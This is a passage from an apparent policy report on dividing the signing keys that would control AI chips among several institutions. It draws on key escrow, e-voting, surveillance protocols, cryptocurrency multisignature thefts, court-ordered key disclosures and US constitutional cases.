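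None of these models measures how real guards behave. In *Insider Threats*, a 2017 discussion at Stanford's CISAC, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realize how little good empirical work there was. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, their paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, does cite one database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

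Shirking is a serious risk for policy keys because reading thousands of lines of code is tedious, and nine signers can each assume that the other eight have done it. Bunn recommends learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. A chip authority could run a similar test by sending the signers an update with a hidden flaw and counting how many notice it. The update would be prepared for a test key that no working chip accepts. Guards usually know when an exercise is taking place, which makes their performance less realistic, but signers would not have to be told about the test.

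### Chips allow more time

The case for letting one person decide alone is much weaker for chips than for nuclear weapons. With three-month licences, a new rule takes effect slowly anyway, so it makes little difference whether the signers approve it in five minutes or five days. An urgent security repair may have to be ready within hours, but that still leaves time to reach several people. If renewals need fewer signatures than new rules, the chips keep running under the old rules while the signers argue, so disagreement does not leave the country defenceless.

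Unelected signers could still obstruct an elected president. But a policy key sets rules for companies and citizens, and in most democracies the head of government cannot write such rules without some control by legislators and courts. Sole control of the key would give a president more power over chips than presidents normally have over other civilian technology. The president's role as commander-in-chief, which complicates any limit on nuclear orders, is also less relevant to a company's data centre, although a government might try to call its chip policy a military matter.

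When a reader suggested in 2016 that Congress should limit the president's nuclear authority by law, Wellerstein replied that a practical check would have to be built into the technology, for example by requiring more than one system to authorize a launch. Adding such a check now would be difficult because presidents have had sole authority for about 80 years, and Knight-Boyle doubts that any president would give it up. AI chip designers could still build in a requirement for several approvers, since no president yet has sole control of the chips.

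## When states have divided keys among their own institutions

American presidents alone control the country's nuclear weapons, but governments have divided some other keys among their own institutions. The United States split the keys to encrypted telephones between two departments, and Estonia and Russia have divided the keys that open online votes. Researchers have also designed a way for three branches of government to open surveillance records together. All of these keys decrypt data, whereas a policy key is used to command AI chips. But each case raises the question of whether the people holding the pieces could refuse a government that wanted to misuse the key.

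### The Clipper chip

By late 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA) knew that AT&T was about to sell a telephone device with strong encryption, which would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration responded by announcing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let the government keep a spare key to every chip.

Each chip had its own permanent 80-bit key, which the government split into two components. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), holding only one component made decryption no easier than holding neither. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, would hold one component, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division would hold the other. This was a two-of-two rule, so either custodian could block a decryption.

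To listen to a call, investigators would go through these steps:

1. They record the encrypted call under a wiretap order. The call includes a data field that contains the chip's serial number and the temporary key for that call, which the chip has encrypted with its permanent key.
2. A decryption device reads the serial number, using a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
3. The investigating agency sends both custodians a written request that gives the serial number, the people involved, and the legal authority and duration of the wiretap. A lawyer on the case assures them that the wiretap is valid.
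4. Each custodian sends its component to the agency. The device combines the two and recovers the key for the call.
5. When the wiretap order expires, the agency ends the device's ability to decrypt calls from that chip.

By law, a judge had to authorize the wiretap, but the court held no component of the key. The device would still have worked if both custodians had released their components without a court order.

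The custodians were not very independent either. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that an escrow agent is ordinarily a disinterested third party who is legally liable for misconduct. The same president could dismiss the heads of Commerce and the Treasury and the attorney general, whose department wanted the wiretaps. The attorney general had set the release procedures by directive, not statute, so a later administration could have secretly told both custodians to hand over their key components.

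Control of the hardware was even more concentrated. NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) says that the Department of Justice and the FBI, which is part of that department, each held half of the family key. The family key revealed only serial numbers, but the FBI would probably also keep all the decryption devices at first. In the prototype, somebody had to switch off access by hand when a wiretap order expired. If nobody did, the custodians could not take back the key components they had released, and the chip could not be given a new key.

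Many people objected before the government had named the custodians. In the notice that adopted the standard, NIST (1994) reported that 213 individuals, 19 industry organizations and seven federal bodies had complained about missing details of the system, and that some comments called the operating procedures unclear. The civil liberties group EPIC writes in *Key Escrow* that the administration blamed much of the criticism on the choice of government agencies as custodians and looked for more acceptable ones.

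By June 1994 a government working group was considering custodians outside the Cabinet departments. Later proposals would have given spare keys to a government-approved "trusted third party". *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes a design in which users choose one or more commercial custodians themselves. A president would find it harder to dismiss a private custodian, but one that needed official approval to stay in business would still depend on the government. Letting users choose makes sense when the key protects their own data, but it would not suit a policy key, because the owner of a data centre would choose a custodian who would never enforce a rule the owner disliked.

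Changing the custodians would probably not have saved Clipper. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) attributes its defeat mainly to fears for innovation and the young digital economy. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it. Companies expected foreign customers to reject a product that gave the US government access to their calls, and software could encrypt calls without the cost of a special chip. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze also found that users could forge the data field, which made the spare key useless, though nobody found a flaw that exposed users' conversations.

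Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted it. The Department of Justice alone bought 9,000 of the AT&T devices that contained it. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in that product line by early 1996, some without the chip. Crypto Museum describes the chip as defunct by 1996. The government kept promoting spare keys in other forms until 1998.

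Clipper shows that formally splitting a key may not reassure people if the same government controls both halves. The program ended too early to show whether either custodian would have refused an improper request. Blaze's discovery also shows chip designers that dividing a key achieves nothing if the owner can bypass the part of the chip that depends on it.

### Keys that open votes

Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005. The voter's device encrypts the vote with a public key and signs the encrypted vote, much like putting a ballot in a plain envelope inside a signed one. Election officials later remove the signatures, shuffle the encrypted votes and decrypt them with a private key.

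According to *Online voting*, by the Estonian broadcaster ERR News, at least five people must be present to use that key, and members of the National Electoral Committee and the State Electoral Office hold the shares. But according to the official election site, Valimised.ee, only committee members have access to the key. The difference matters because office staff might all answer to one manager.

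How easily holders could block a count depends on both the threshold and the number of shares. Requiring fewer than all of the shares protects against accidents, such as the lost share that spoiled a scholarly society's election. The protection any divided key offers also depends on who can appoint and dismiss the holders.

Estonia has other protections that do not depend on the holders' honesty. The server that collects the votes has no access to the private key, according to University of Tartu course material. Five dishonest holders could open the votes, but to learn how a particular person voted, they would also need a copy of that vote from before officials removed the voter's signature. They could not use the key to cast votes, because each vote needs the voter's own signature.

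According to Vinkel, officials also destroy the key after they announce the results, so people who later gain power over the holders cannot use it. A policy key, however, has to remain usable for as long as the chips need updates, which may span several elections and changes of government.

Russia used a similar-looking arrangement in the parliamentary elections of 2021. Vakarjuk, Snetkov and Willemson, in *Russian Federal Remote E-voting Scheme of 2021*, pieced together how the federal system worked from incomplete official documents:

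1. The election organiser created a private key in front of observers and the media, split it with Shamir's method, and gave the shares to holders of its own choosing. It then deleted the original.
2. A separate component, the tallier, created a second private key inside a hardware security module. Opening the votes required both keys.
3. After voting ended, the organiser collected the shares, rebuilt its whole key and published it.
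4. The tallier used the two keys to decrypt the totals, without opening individual votes.

The holders could include election observers and members of the organiser's own committee. An organiser that chooses who guards its key can choose people who will return it on request, although Vakarjuk and colleagues do not criticise the holders' independence. The organiser also had the complete key before the split and again after the vote, so the public had to trust that it kept no copy.

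Vakarjuk and colleagues contrasted this with the usual method, distributed key generation, and found no explanation for why the designers had not used it. Rostelecom, a state-controlled company that helped develop the system, also managed the voter registration component and the data centres for the election's blockchain. The operators of the equipment therefore had close ties to the state holding the election.

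The divided key would have stopped anyone from seeing results early, as intended, unless the organiser and the tallier colluded. But it could not stop somebody from adding votes. Vakarjuk and colleagues found that observers could verify the arithmetic of the final count but could not detect votes cast in the names of people who had stayed at home. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The digital steal* (2024) reports that online votes gave victory to nine pro-government candidates who had lost on paper ballots. That does not prove fraud, because people who vote online may have different preferences, but the divided key could not show whether fraud had occurred.

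Moscow had its own online voting system, and its problems show how somebody might bypass the key holders. *Why Russia's electronic voting system threatens electoral integrity worldwide*, published by the Russian politics website Riddle, reports that a programmer found a second, non-public ledger and an unprotected table of recorded votes and encryption logs. The table would have let the organisers work out how each person had voted without using anyone's key share. Somebody could bypass the holders of a policy key in the same way if the manufacturer kept a separate signing key for repairs, or if engineers could change a chip's rules through a test port.

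### A key for each branch of government

In 2010 the FBI was looking for bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits. It obtained lists of the phones that had been near three of the robbed banks and searched for a number that appeared on every list. The search led to an arrest, but the lists also gave the FBI the numbers of about 150,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) proposed a way to find the common phone number without revealing the others. In the version Quartz described in *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals*, the court that authorized the search, the FBI and a legislative oversight body each hold a key. Every phone number is encrypted with all three keys, so no two of these institutions can read a number without the third.

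The agencies must compare phone numbers that nobody can read. The stored records use ElGamal encryption, which adds fresh randomness each time, so two encrypted copies of the same number look unrelated. To make matches visible, the agencies convert the records to Pohlig-Hellman encryption, which always turns the same number into the same result.

Pohlig-Hellman encryption raises a number to a secret power modulo a prime. The agencies can apply their powers in any order and get the same result. For example, modulo 23, raising 2 to the power of 3 gives 8, and raising 8 to the power of 5 gives 16. Using 5 first and then 3 also gives 16. Real systems use far larger numbers, so that nobody can work backwards without the secret powers.

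Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describe the whole procedure:

1. The agencies agree on which encrypted lists to compare, and each creates a temporary Pohlig-Hellman key.
2. The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from every record, adds a Pohlig-Hellman layer and passes the records on. The other agencies do the same in turn.
3. Once all the ElGamal layers are gone, matching phone numbers have matching encrypted forms. The agencies look for those that appear on every list.
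4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, which makes the results unreadable.
5. Otherwise, the agencies remove the remaining layers from the matches alone, then delete their temporary keys.

The fourth step lets each branch veto a search based on how many people it would identify. A judge who sees that a search would identify 5,000 people instead of two can stop it before anyone learns their names. Before signing a policy update, signers could similarly have an independent program count how many chips it would restrict and how many it would exempt.

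The procedure is also fast enough for real investigations. It took 10.5 minutes with 150,000 encrypted records divided among three servers, while the first version took nearly two hours. Segal and colleagues chose three agencies to match the three branches of government.

They also designed a protocol for tracing a suspect's contacts through phone companies' records. The warrant specifies a phone number, how many calls away from it the search may go, and how many contacts a phone may have before the search stops following its calls. That last limit keeps a suspect's call to a popular pizzeria from adding all its other customers to the search. The phone companies return the contacts encrypted, and the agencies can then compare them with other lists.

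In a test with three agencies, four simulated phone companies and data from a Slovak social network, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted records took just under two minutes. The phone companies act on a request only if every agency has signed it. This multi-signature list with a three-of-three rule is the part of the design most like a policy key, because a phone company's computer, like an AI chip, checks for all the required signatures before carrying out an instruction.

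Both protocols protect innocent people only if at least one agency refuses to collude. Contact tracing also requires that the phone companies not collude and that every participant follow the steps correctly. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that if all the agencies colluded, the public would be no better off than under existing surveillance.

The three key holders would not be equally independent. A US president appoints both the FBI director and federal judges but can dismiss only the director. A legislative overseer would probably depend on whichever party controlled the legislature. Who controls the servers matters just as much. In the experiment, all three agencies' servers ran in one private cloud, which is reasonable for measuring speed. If a government did the same, the cloud's administrators might be able to copy all three keys.

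In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford answer critics who think governments will never adopt such limits, or that a "rubber-stamp" court will set them too high to matter. They accept that surveillance works this way now but argue that public pressure could change it. That is a reason to keep working on the protocols, but it isn't evidence that courts would use their keys well. The security consultant Eleanor Saitta objected to the approach itself, arguing that governments should have less access to the data.

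Monteiro surveys later designs that bring in people outside the government. In one, custodians such as district courts, non-profit groups and universities must jointly approve a request to unlock a phone. The system then picks members of the public at random, and the police must physically obtain those people's devices to complete the unlocking. Nobody could bribe these people in advance because nobody would know who they were. However, the designers concede that police could defeat the system by secretly coercing all the custodians or routinely silencing the people chosen.

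Another design, ARLEAS, opens a message only after a judge approves the request and information about it appears on a public ledger. This resembles Buterin's suggestion that chips should require proof of publication. ARLEAS would not stop a corrupt judge from working with corrupt police, but they could not hide that an interception had taken place.

None of these systems is ready for general use. Monteiro reports that researchers on different sides of the debate agree on this, and *SoK* (2025) still treats the feasibility of properly limited police access as an open technical question.

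### Opening data and commanding machines

A single misuse of a decryption key does permanent harm, because nobody can make a secret private again after someone has read it. If someone misuses a policy key to issue a bad update, the signers can reverse it by issuing a new one, unless a faction has used the bad update to remove them.

A keyholder's refusal also has different effects for Clipper keys and chip licences. If the Treasury had withheld its half of a Clipper key, the police would have lost evidence but the telephone would have kept working. If a keyholder refuses to sign a chip's operating licence, the chip eventually slows or stops. Two-of-two and three-of-three rules are therefore safer for opening data than for keeping chips running.

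Clipper was designed to let police decrypt a call without the target's knowledge. By contrast, a policy update has to reach the chip through equipment the owner controls, so the owner can keep a copy and show it to a court or a journalist. This makes abuse easier to discover, unless a faction sends a secret exemption only to its friends.

In the debate over unlocking phones, the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that manufacturers sign software updates perhaps once a month, while police would need an unlocking key many times a day. When a key is used often, more people handle it and have a chance to steal it. A key that signs separate licences for thousands of data centres would be used almost as often as an unlocking key, so it would be harder to guard than one that signs occasional policy updates for every chip.

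A US National Academies report added that a stolen unlocking key opens a seized phone at once, whereas a thief with an update key still has to write harmful software and get it onto the device. That last step would be easier on AI chips with expiring licences, because their owners would be under pressure to install the thief's update.

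## Cases in which divided keys were stolen, lost or compelled

Cryptocurrency firms have more experience of attacks on divided keys than any government. Many protect customers' money with rules like those proposed for a policy key, and anyone who gathers enough signatures can move the money within minutes. Divided keys have also failed because a holder lost a share. Governments have used court orders and secret notices to get around keys held by companies or their customers.

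### Too few independent holders

The Ronin Network, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, used the equivalent of Rule A. Nine computers called validators each had a signing key, and any five could approve a withdrawal from the Ronin bridge, which held the money players had moved in from Ethereum. However, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators.

Sky Mavis could also obtain a fifth signature. In November 2021, when it was struggling with a surge of users, the Axie DAO, which ran another validator, let it sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), nobody cancelled the permission.

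In March 2022 attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee. The theft required five signatures, and the attackers obtained all of them by compromising that one company. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars in two transactions. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers and put the loss at $620 million.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators. It raised the threshold to eight of nine and, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. The higher threshold would have stopped this attack, because the attackers had only five signatures. But Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators tended to fall behind or get stuck. If each of nine signers has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, an eight-of-nine threshold cannot be met 23% of the time, compared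 with 0.09% for five of nine. Adding validators avoids this trade-off only if other organisations run them.

Signers of a policy key could easily make the same mistake of forgetting to cancel a permission. People under pressure lend their authority for good reasons, as the DNSSEC volunteers did when they sent in their safe deposit keys during the pandemic. A permission that expires after a week is safer than one that somebody has to remember to cancel. An auditor could also count how many signatures each organisation can produce. At Ronin, the count for Sky Mavis would have been five.

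The theft went unnoticed for six days, although anyone could have seen it on the blockchain. Sky Mavis had no system for spotting large withdrawals and learned of the theft only when a user was unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. A public log of policy updates would likewise need people assigned to read it.

Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, suffered a theft even though it splits its key among 150 validators, requires 100 of them to sign, and replaces the key every three days. CoinLab's *Chainflip hack explained* dates the theft to 21 November 2026. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that the attacker took about $12 million with a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found out how the key leaked, but did not immediately publish the details.

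Stealing 100 separate shares in three days would be difficult. A fault common to many validators, such as a flaw in their software, seems more likely, though this is a guess. If the guess is right, the institutions that share a policy key should use signing devices from different manufacturers.

### Signers who approved the wrong thing

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025 without anyone stealing its keys. The money was in a wallet that required at least three signatures, and the authorized people supplied them. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe what happened:

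1. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the supplier of the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions.
2. They altered the page so that it misbehaved only when Bybit was using this wallet.
3. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the page sent a different request to their signing devices.
4. The request moved no money. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who could then empty the wallet without any more signatures.

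Sygnia's investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. DL News reported that a second security firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions. The FBI attributed the hack to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

A signing device with its own screen can protect against a falsified web page, but only if the signer understands what the screen shows. Here, the genuine and false requests were both long strings of data. The most important difference was in the field that set the type of operation, and Bybit had legitimately used the false request's type a month earlier. Extra signers would probably not have helped, because they would have relied on the same page. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* likewise concludes that requiring several signatures does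 not make a wallet secure if attackers can deceive the signers.

The false request was equivalent to a policy update that changes who approves later updates. Bybit's wallet required the same three signatures for it as for an ordinary payment. Under the tiers proposed earlier, a chip would require seven signatures to change the signers and five to change a setting. If a request would change the signers, the signing device could also warn the signer of this in plain words and ask for a different PIN.

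Attackers used a similar deception in 2026 against Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Drift had a security council of five, and any two members could approve an administrative change. The attackers tricked two of them into signing such changes in advance. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that Solana transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but an optional feature kept these valid indefinitely. On 1 April the attackers used the signed transactions to take control of the platform. They then made it accept a worthless token as collateral and withdrew about $285 million of real assets.

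Drift had replaced its signing arrangement five days earlier, but Four Pillars found that the attackers regained access to signers under the new one. According to BlockSec, the attackers deceived signers through phishing or misleading signing requests. Replacing signers offers little protection if the new ones can be deceived in the same way.

A three-of-five rule would have forced the attackers to deceive one more person. An expiry date on each signature would have made their stored signatures useless. The sample code by Petrie and Aarne has a similar gap, which signers could close by signing a date along with the firmware's hash. The chip could then reject a months-old approval.

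### Independent displays and reproducible builds

A policy update is harder to check than a payment. A screen can show a payment's amount and recipient, but the hash of a firmware file does not show what the file does.

Reproducible builds help close this gap. Engineers write firmware as readable source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that the chip runs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who uses the same source and tools gets an identical file with an identical hash.

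The signers of a policy key could use it like this:

1. The agency that proposes an update gives every institution the source code and a list of the tools needed to compile it.
2. Engineers who work for each institution read the code, compile it on their own computers and calculate the hash.
3. The engineers give the hash to their institution's signer on paper.
4. The signer checks that the same hash appears on the screen of a signing device that the proposing agency does not control, and only then signs.

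Comparing hashes from independent builds would catch a file that somebody had altered after the engineers reviewed the source. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was compiling its network-management software. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. An independent build from clean source code would have produced a different hash. A reproducible build does not reveal an exemption hidden in the source itself, so somebody still has to read the source to find it. The hashes will also match if every institution uses the same corrupted compiler.

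Rivas and colleagues suggest simplifying the system. A wallet limited to the few functions Bybit needed could have shown each request in readable form. Most policy updates could similarly be changes to settings, which a device can display as a sentence such as "raise the computing limit for all chips by 10%". Rivas and colleagues also suggest automatically checking each transaction against fixed rules. For a policy key, each institution could run a program that flagged any update that named particular devices or changed the list of signers.

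How signers respond when one of them notices a problem matters as much as the check itself. Suppose each of nine signers independently has a 20% chance of spotting a hidden exemption. Under Rule A, if those who spot it merely decline to sign, at least five must spot it to stop the update, and the chance of that is 2%. If one objection is enough to make the others look again, the chance of catching the exemption rises to 87%.

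### Lost keys

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body of cryptographers, locked itself out of the results of its own election. It had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three. According to the association's notice to members, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, this rule kept any two trustees from colluding to learn individual votes or decide the outcome.

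One trustee, Moti Yung, then permanently lost his key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that nobody could count the votes, so the association annulled the election. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than lockout.

For the new election, the IACR adopted a two-of-three rule and clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him, according to Turner. If each trustee has an independent 10% chance of losing a key, the new rule reduces the risk of lockout from 27% to 2.8%. If each has the same chance of being corrupt, the rule raises the risk of collusion from 0.1% to 2.8%.

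In a comparable failure in March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes from a national referendum day because the USB sticks needed to unlock them did not work. Adding people does not help if the equipment they all depend on fails. The DNSSEC officers' habit of switching off the HSM with their spare credentials is a good way to find such faults early.

The IACR could recover by holding its election again. Chips with a permanent public key would have no such remedy.

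### Orders from a court or a minister

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted data about one of them, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had recently leaked NSA documents. A federal court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected every user's connection. Levison first supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did so after two days and closed the service. A secrecy order prevented him from telling his users why.

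Dividing Lavabit's keys among five employees would not have helped much, because the same judge could have fined all five and ordered them to keep quiet. Hardware that never released the keys might have been more useful. The court could still have ordered Lavabit to decrypt one user's traffic, but the FBI would not have obtained the keys to every user's traffic unless the court also made Lavabit surrender the hardware.

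In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The FBI could not safely guess the passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. It wanted Apple to write software without that limit and sign it, because the phone would run the software only with Apple's signature. The order allowed Apple to make the software work on that phone alone. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and argued that complying would lead to many similar demands.

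The California order to Apple is the closest American precedent for an order to sign a policy update. Prosecutors did not ask for the signing key, but in a later brief they cited the Lavabit case and suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signature if it preferred not to do the work itself. The courts never settled whether the order was lawful, because the government dropped the case in March 2016 after a third party unlocked the phone.

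If the phone had also needed another company's signature, the FBI could have asked the same judge for a second order. A second signer in a different court's territory would have been a stronger obstacle, because a judge there might have ruled differently. Less than two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case. Publicity also helped Apple, because the company could explain its position to customers and seek support from other technology companies.

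A company that receives a secret order in Britain does not have that advantage. A minister can give a company a "technical capability notice" that requires it to maintain the ability to provide readable data. A judicial commissioner reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016). The Act requires the company to comply and forbids it and its staff from revealing that the notice exists without the minister's permission. The government can enforce both duties by injunction. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds further requirements.

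The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to users' iCloud accounts on their own devices, so Apple cannot read the accounts. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, after receiving the notice. The Record pointed out at the time that if a notice was the reason for the withdrawal, Apple could not lawfully have said so.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported that Britain issued a new order the following month. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as aimed only at British users. Apple began a second legal challenge in July 2026.

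On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the British government had given Apple a secret encryption notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the argument that confirming this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

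The tribunal's judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress. They wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general and vice-president, but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress.

If a government gave similar notices to all nine holders of a policy key, each would have to sign, and none could warn the public or find out whether the others were resisting. A higher threshold would only require the government to send more notices. The secrecy would also let it punish many signers at once without political backlash. The government would probably need a new law to do this, because the British one was written for telecommunications and postal companies.

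A government could also bypass the signers. Apple's Advanced Data Protection gave each user a separate key, which divided control more thoroughly than any policy key would. The UK government did not need to approach the users because it could put pressure on Apple. A government that could not get a policy key's signers to cooperate might similarly order the manufacturer to build chips with a weaker signature check.

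Foreign pressure seems to have helped protect Americans, but Britain later renewed its demand for British users' data. Foreign holders of a domestic policy key might likewise use their leverage to protect their own citizens and companies first.

The British government argues that such decisions belong to elected governments and independent judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a serious objection to any signing rule meant to resist legal orders. Signers who can defy an abusive order can also defy a lawful one to repair a dangerous flaw, and the chip has no way to distinguish the two. A rule that makes an order visible is easier to justify. If chips accepted only updates whose full text had appeared in a public log, signers could still obey a secret order, but other people would see the result and could challenge it in court.

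### Which failures more signers would fix

| Case | Approvals needed | What went wrong | Would more signers have helped? | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company could produce five signatures | Yes, if other organisations had supplied them | Limit the signatures one organisation can produce |
| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 | Signers saw a false request | No, if they relied on the same page | Readable displays from an independent supplier |
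| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | Attackers stored signatures obtained by deception | Somewhat, with a higher threshold | Signatures that expire |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | The key leaked in an undisclosed way | Probably not | Unclear until the cause is public |
| IACR, 2025 | 3 of 3 | One trustee lost a key | Only as spares, with the threshold kept at three | Require two of three |
| Lavabit, 2013 | 1 company | A court ordered the owner to hand over the keys | Not if the same court could order all of them | Hardware that never releases a key |
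| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | 1 company | A court ordered Apple to write and sign software | Only if some answered to another court | Public orders and a right of appeal |
| Apple and Britain, from 2025 | None, since users held their own keys | A secret notice to the supplier | No | Public orders and independent control of the design |

No signing rule can solve the problem in the last three rows if one authority can lawfully order every signer, or the manufacturer, to comply and stay silent. Protection then has to come from the law, from people outside that authority's reach, or from chips that make a secret update impossible.

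These cases are a biased sample. Cryptocurrency thefts usually come to light quickly because they leave a public record and angry customers. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the security firm CertiK had already counted $268 million in November losses, $208 million of it from 11 wallet breaches. Collusion among signers is harder to detect because the signatures are valid and the participants want to keep it quiet. Secret orders may also stay hidden, and the public learned of the British notice only because somebody told the press.

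The record is also biased in the other direction, because divided keys that work rarely make the news. A signer who turns down a bribe or refuses a suspicious file may never tell anyone outside the organisation. The known cases therefore cannot show how often divided keys fail, or whether theft or collusion is the more common cause. The thieves were also outsiders who had to break in or deceive someone, whereas a faction in government may already employ the signers and control the buildings where they work.

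## How courts and legislatures have performed as second approvers

In the disputes over Apple's software, judges decided whether a government could compel a company to sign. Rule B makes judges and legislators signers themselves. Both already approve or block some executive decisions, so their record gives some idea of how they would use a key. But the US Constitution treats courts and legislatures very differently.

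### Whether members of Congress could hold a key

In 1974, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. Federal law let either house of Congress cancel such a suspension by its own vote, and the House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's in December 1975. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that such one-house cancellations were unconstitutional because when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both houses must pass the measure and the president must be able to veto it.

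A legislator who held a required policy key would have more power than the House had over Chadha, because one member could stop an update by refusing to sign, without a vote in either chamber. Justice White's dissent contains the best defence of such a power. He argued that the House had made no new law, because Chadha was deportable until the executive and both houses accepted that he could stay. A refusal to sign an update likewise leaves the old rules in force. The majority rejected this reasoning, so a scheme that relied on it would need the Court to change its mind.

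Congress might instead try to appoint a trusted official as its signer, but *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) makes that difficult. A deficit law required the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress could remove the comptroller general, and the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Justice White, dissenting, replied that removal required specific grounds and a joint resolution, which the president could veto. No Congress had ever removed a comptroller general, so the threat was remote, but the majority thought the power alone was enough to make the officer subservient.

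Signers at executive agencies have the opposite problem, because the president could probably dismiss them for refusing to sign, even during a fixed term, unless they came under an exception for Federal Reserve governors. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 in June 2026. The World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve exception.

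The closest precedent for Rule B is a review board for Washington's two airports. In 1986 Congress agreed to lease the airports to a regional authority on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's main decisions. The Supreme Court struck down the board in 1991. It said that agents of Congress could not use the veto if it was an executive power, and that Congress could use it only by passing a law if it was a legislative power. Three justices dissented, pointing out that Virginia and the District of Columbia had created the authority under their own laws and accepted the board. A group of states could make the same argument for a chip authority, but it would be weak if Congress had insisted on seats for legislators. Congress later replaced the airport veto with a power to make recommendations and delay decisions, and an appeals court struck that down too.

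Rule B would therefore probably be unconstitutional in the United States if members of Congress held three of the nine keys. A lawful alternative is to require an act of Congress for each important update. The presiding officers of the two houses already sign every bill to certify that it has passed, and they could add a digital signature that the chips would check. Their signatures would only record a decision that both houses and the president had made. But the chips could not verify that a vote had taken place, so an officer could sign without a vote or refuse to sign after one.

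### Whether judges could sign

Judges have a stronger claim to a key because they already authorize executive action in advance. Police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home, and since 1968 federal law has required a judge's order for most wiretaps. But the Constitution limits federal judges to judicial work. In 1792 several of them refused to assess the pension claims of disabled veterans, partly because the secretary of war could overrule their findings. Courts have repeated in more recent cases that Congress may not impose executive or administrative duties on judges.

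In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld by eight votes to one a commission that Congress had created to write binding rules for federal criminal sentences. At least three of its seven voting members had to be judges. The Court reasoned that judges had always decided sentences, and that those on the commission were serving as commissioners rather than as a court. Justice Scalia dissented, calling the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" because it made rules without deciding any cases.

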